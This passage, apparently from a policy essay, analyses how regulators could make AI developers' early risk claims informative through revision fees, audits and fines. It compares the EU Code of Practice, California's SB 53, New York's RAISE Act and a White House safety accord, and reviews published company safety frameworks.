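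The measure has to track the danger closely. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and a threshold for computing power could miss frontier models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic proposes measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. These measures could show, before a new model appears, that development is speeding up. But the figures come from inside the company, so independent evaluators would have to verify them before the regulator could use them as triggers.

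A trigger that cancels the revision fee weakens the early claim. It is most likely to operate when models turn out unexpectedly capable, which is also when the fee is most likely to fall due. Suppose it operates in four out of five cases where the dangerous capability emerges. A pessimistic developer that claims low risk then expects to pay only a fifth of what it otherwise would, so the lowest fee that separates pessimistic developers from the others rises from 6 to 30. At that fee, the regulator would have to audit every "safe" report to which the fee still applied.

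The trigger could instead change only the fees for new claims. The regulator could also publish the whole schedule in advance, for example a fee of 15 that falls to 8 once the odds of the dangerous capability have quadrupled. Developers would then know how the terms could change, as the theory requires. If the cost of delay rises, the regulator can audit more often without reopening any claim. However, a published schedule reduces the regulator's discretion and helps only with changes its authors thought to measure.

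### Claims that depend on stated events

Developers could also name the events on which their claims depend. Suppose the pessimist is equally likely to use a new training method or not. Its chance of producing the dangerous capability is 0.9 with the method and 0.1 without it, so the overall chance is 0.5. It could claim low risk provided it does not use the method. The regulator would learn more from this than from a plain high-risk claim, because it identifies the source of the danger.

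The condition must cover the benefits of the claim as well as the fee. With the fee set at 6, the developer would expect to gain 2.7 from the claim if using the new method cancelled the fee but left the lighter conditions in place. The regulator would then have allowed lighter conditions for the dangerous method without receiving any promise about it. If the lighter conditions applied only when the developer didn't use the method, it would still expect to gain 1.2, and the ordinary conditions would cover the riskier model.

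Each exception weakens the developer's promise, and developers will prefer exceptions that are likely to coincide with bad news. The regulator should therefore offer a short list of events it can verify and make developers choose from it before training begins. A rival's release may make delay more expensive, but it should not cancel the fee, because it does not make the developer's own model safer.

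## What current AI disclosure rules bind, update and check

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers the most advanced models. Under that part, a developer that signs the code must explain in a report to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, why it considers its model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. If one of those conditions arises, the developer must update the report. These duties are separate from the high-risk duties that the EU postponed in July 2026.

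Three American regimes also call for safety information from developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to closely resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The table compares all four regimes with the three-step proposal.

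| Regime | What developers claim early | Whether it binds | What triggers an update | Who checks | Cost of a false or revised claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | When they will reach the next risk tier; why a model's risks are acceptable | The forecast does not; signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable | Listed conditions, new capabilities or uses, incidents; otherwise every six months for top models | The AI Office and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Fines for breaching the AI Act; none for honest revision |
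| SB 53 | How they will assess and manage catastrophic risk | Yes, but they can rewrite it | Yearly review, material changes; internal-use summaries every three months | The attorney general; outside evaluators are optional | Up to $1 million per violation; honest and reasonable statements are exempt |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Yes, but they can rewrite it | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
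| White House Accord | A roadmap for safety controls | Not legally | No fixed trigger | An auditor the company hires and a board committee | No stated penalty |

### Forecasts without consequences

The EU Code comes closest to a forward commitment. Signatories divide each major risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state the assumptions behind it. They must also describe how they plan to develop a model over the next six months and how later models may differ.

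This forecast does not affect what the developer will face later, and the Code's preamble describes information about future developments as subject to change. Suppose a developer believes it has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the next tier within a year but reports 20 per cent. Under a quadratic scoring rule with a scale of $1 million, this would cost it $90,000 more on average than reporting 50 per cent. The Code imposes no such cost, so the developer risks a penalty only if the AI Office can show that the report was misleading.

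Adding a scoring rule would not be enough for the AI Office, because the developer defines the tiers and decides when a model has reached one. A developer that had forecast a late date could delay that decision. A developer could also forecast a range so wide that no outcome would contradict it. The Code also lets developers draw on joint forecasts with other companies. This helps protect trade secrets, but if every company files the same date, the AI Office cannot tell which of them is ahead.

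In California, the early claim is a published framework in which a large developer explains how it will assess and manage catastrophic risk. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the legal definition of that risk, which covers a model's contribution to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The framework binds the developer because the state can fine it for breaking its own rules. But the framework describes procedures, so the optimist and the pessimist in the two-developer example could publish identical ones, and a reader could not tell which of them expects trouble.

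Companies have agreed to even less under the Accord at this stage. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the six companies agreed to announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. A roadmap could show how seriously a company takes a danger, but the company does not have to state how probable it thinks the danger is.

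### When the second report is due

The Code sets stricter rules for updates. A developer must revise its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think its original explanation no longer holds. These grounds include the conditions the developer itself listed, new capabilities from further training, new uses, serious incidents, near misses and better testing methods. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

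Every update includes a changelog explaining what the developer revised and why. These records could eventually help the AI Office recognise biased forecasts, since an honest developer's revisions should average zero. But a developer that releases four models a year would need five years to make the 20 claims used in the earlier example. The Code also allows developers to describe risk with labels such as "moderate", which the AI Office could not average.

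The first report on a model is not due until its release. A developer using a model internally, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for six weeks, would not yet have to send the AI Office a report on it. The Code does require lighter tests throughout development, but the developer chooses when to run them.

California's law covers this stage more directly. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. Even on the three-month schedule, the first summary covering Mythos Preview could have arrived after the six weeks were over. But a fixed date does prevent a developer from postponing its update by postponing the release.

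The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that large developers in California must also update their frameworks every year. If they make a material change at another time, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders therefore get a reason for each change, but a developer can still weaken a promise as long as it explains why.

Incidents can also reveal that an early claim was wrong. California's legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. The EU Code counts near misses as grounds for an update, so the AI Office can learn about a danger before it hurts anyone. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health. New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents.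 *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House task force told companies in October to report incidents too, but the Accord itself has no schedule for revising earlier claims.

### Who checks the reports

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office can therefore check a developer's report without waiting for an accident.

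The EU AI Office may still struggle to judge what it finds. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers still decide what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. They do not have to disclose these as decisions. Two developers with the same results could stop testing at different points and both report an acceptable risk. The paper proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. Hungary has gone further, proposing to place EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

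GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers use different methods, baselines and formats to evaluate biological risks, which makes their results hard to compare and limits the AI Office's ability to check one developer against another. Developers are also less consistent in evaluating programmes that give trusted users special access, even though a developer may release its most dangerous model only through such a programme.

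The Code requires outside evaluators to have no financial or management dependence on the developer. After releasing a model, the developer must give an adequate number of them free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is comparable to one already judged safe. This makes it easier to find capabilities that are not visible in the public version. The developer may not train on the tests without permission, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

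But the developer still selects the evaluators, using criteria it publishes. The duty of financial independence reduces the risk of bias, but some risk remains because an evaluator may want to keep its access to future models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on the independence and expertise evaluators need. The AI Office could also assign evaluators itself, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors.

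California lets developers decide whether to use outside evaluators. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that reports released with a new model must disclose the results of risk assessments and whether any third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The law protects whistleblowers, who may know about test results that the developer left out, but a state cannot decide in advance how often they come forward.

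The Accord does promise an outside check. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies must hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors will examine whether the controls work, which is a different question from whether the company told the government the truth about a model. And because each company hires its own auditor, it can choose a lenient one, as the plants in Gujarat could.

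Congress may eventually replace these promises with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three pending federal bills that would have a new regulator oversee evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Companies may therefore take the Accord more seriously than its legal status suggests, because they need the government's goodwill.

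### What a false claim costs

Fines under the AI Act can reach 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and also apply to incorrect or misleading answers to the AI Office's requests. Developers that sign the Code can still be fined, because following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

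California's penalties are much smaller, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million during the bill's passage, according to the Assembly's analysis. The attorney general enforces the penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

To see what this difference means in the audit example, suppose that a developer caught hiding a danger has to add the same $10 million in safeguards as one that reports it, and also pay the maximum fine for a single violation. The table shows how often a regulator would have to audit "safe" reports to make honesty worthwhile, if audits were always accurate.

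| Fine for hiding the danger | Audit rate needed without a revision fee | Audit rate needed with a fee of $6 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California) | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| $3 million (New York, later violations) | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| $10 million (California's original bill) | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| $300 million (EU, for annual turnover of $10 billion) | 0.03 | 0.05 |

As before, the fee raises the audit rate. California requires no audits, so a $1 million fine would deter false reports only if whistleblowers and investigators exposed about nine out of ten of them. Prosecutors could treat one deception as several violations, and a scandal could cost a developer more than the fine. Even so, the legal penalty is low for companies that earn billions from their models.

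New York fines later violations more than the first, which avoids a weakness found among banks, which had less to lose from further exceptions once they had crossed a threshold. In Europe, the fine is large enough that the AI Office's greater difficulty is proving that a developer broke a rule. A wrong forecast does not prove this.

California's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk similarly exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A developer that sincerely put the risk at 10 per cent after ignoring alarming test results would meet the first condition but probably not the second. The law therefore gives an overconfident developer some reason to examine its evidence, which a penalty only for lying would not do.

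The Code contains one indirect penalty for inaccurate early claims. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties such as how accurate similar past assessments were. A developer that had repeatedly underestimated its models should therefore accept less risk. But the developer sets the margin itself, so the AI Office would have to insist that it reflect past errors.

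### Company frameworks as voluntary commitments

Both the Code and SB 53 build on frameworks that companies had already begun to write themselves. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers promised to publish policies on how they would identify and limit severe risks. These policies take the form of forward commitments, in which a company announces what it will do if a future model crosses a threshold.

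*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks then available. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent and gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the first three dimensions below, another scored governance, and two more reviewed every score.

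| Framework | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

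The last row suggests that most companies could improve considerably by adopting what others already promise. The best combined score is lowest for analysing risks, which includes setting thresholds and stating how much risk is acceptable. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining acceptable risk. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, which gives an auditor little to check. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits.

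The scores measure what companies wrote, not how well they kept their word. A company could score well by publishing ambitious promises that it then ignored, or badly despite strong private practices. The rankings also depend on the choice of criteria. Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind here, while AI Lab Watch's assessment gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

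In October 2024, the second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold for AI that could speed up AI research enough to compress two years of recent progress into one. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2, from May 2025. In version 3, released in February 2026 after their assessment closed, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short, but introduced regular risk reports.

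In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that it had not yet reached a twofold speed-up. METR reviewed the private version and was less sure, and in November it gave its own estimate of the company's pace. The claim went from a first statement to an outside review in just over two years. Anthropic had agreed to the review voluntarily, and no rule penalized it for the difference between its public statement and METR's view.

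xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, followed a different course. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released a model called Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, despite having committed to share its evaluation results.

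Under the three-step proposal, Grok 4 would have stayed subject to the thresholds in force when its training began, and xAI could have changed them only for later models. A company may have good reasons to drop a threshold, such as discovering that a test measures the wrong skill. But Stelling and colleagues found that without changelogs and justifications, outsiders cannot easily distinguish such improvements from weaker commitments. The Code and SB 53 now require companies to explain these changes but do not prevent them.

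### The missing revision fee

The revision fee is the element most often missing. None of the four regimes attaches heavier consequences to bad news from a developer that made an optimistic claim earlier, or offers lighter conditions in return for such a claim, as Fryer's two-track proposal would. Because every developer within a regime faces much the same terms, its early claim cannot reveal its private assessment through a choice between terms, which is how sequential screening works.

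Binding a developer to its own words can make those words less informative if it gets no reward for being precise. A developer in California that promises to pause when a model scores above 50 per cent on a hacking test can be fined for failing to pause, while one that says only that it may consider pausing has promised almost nothing that it could break. Stelling and colleagues say that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework, which makes cautious wording more attractive. Legislators could counter this by requiring measurable thresholds, as the EU Code does, or by rewarding developers for precise promises.

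A reward for low-risk claims would require a larger penalty. Suppose California offered lighter conditions worth $3 million for a low-risk claim and charged its present maximum penalty of $1 million for revising it. The optimist would expect to gain $2.9 million by making the claim and the pessimist $2.5 million, so both would make it. The fee would have to be at least $6 million to separate them.

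Lawmakers still have a good reason to leave out the fee, since it would require more audits. If qualified evaluators are scarce, it may be better to give up some information at the start and keep the burden on honest updates low. The Code follows this approach by treating forecasts as subject to change and stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. California's exemption for honest and reasonable statements has the same advantage.

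The regimes also sensibly stop short of full public disclosure. Developers give the AI Office nearly unredacted reports but can publish summaries that leave out sensitive details. California's annual reports on critical incidents, which start in 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. These limits make it less likely that rivals will learn from a warning who is ahead.

No regime here tests the full mechanism, so if developers are frank under SB 53 or evasive under the Code, that will be only weak evidence of how they would respond to a revision fee.

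The AI Office could test part of the idea under its existing powers. It already receives developers' forecasts of when they will reach the next risk tier, and could ask them to state the probability of reaching it within a fixed period. It could then have outside evaluators decide whether a model had reached the tier, and compare their findings with the forecasts. Even without charging developers for revising their early claims, this would show whether those claims contain information that the regulator lacks. If they did not, a fee would serve little purpose.
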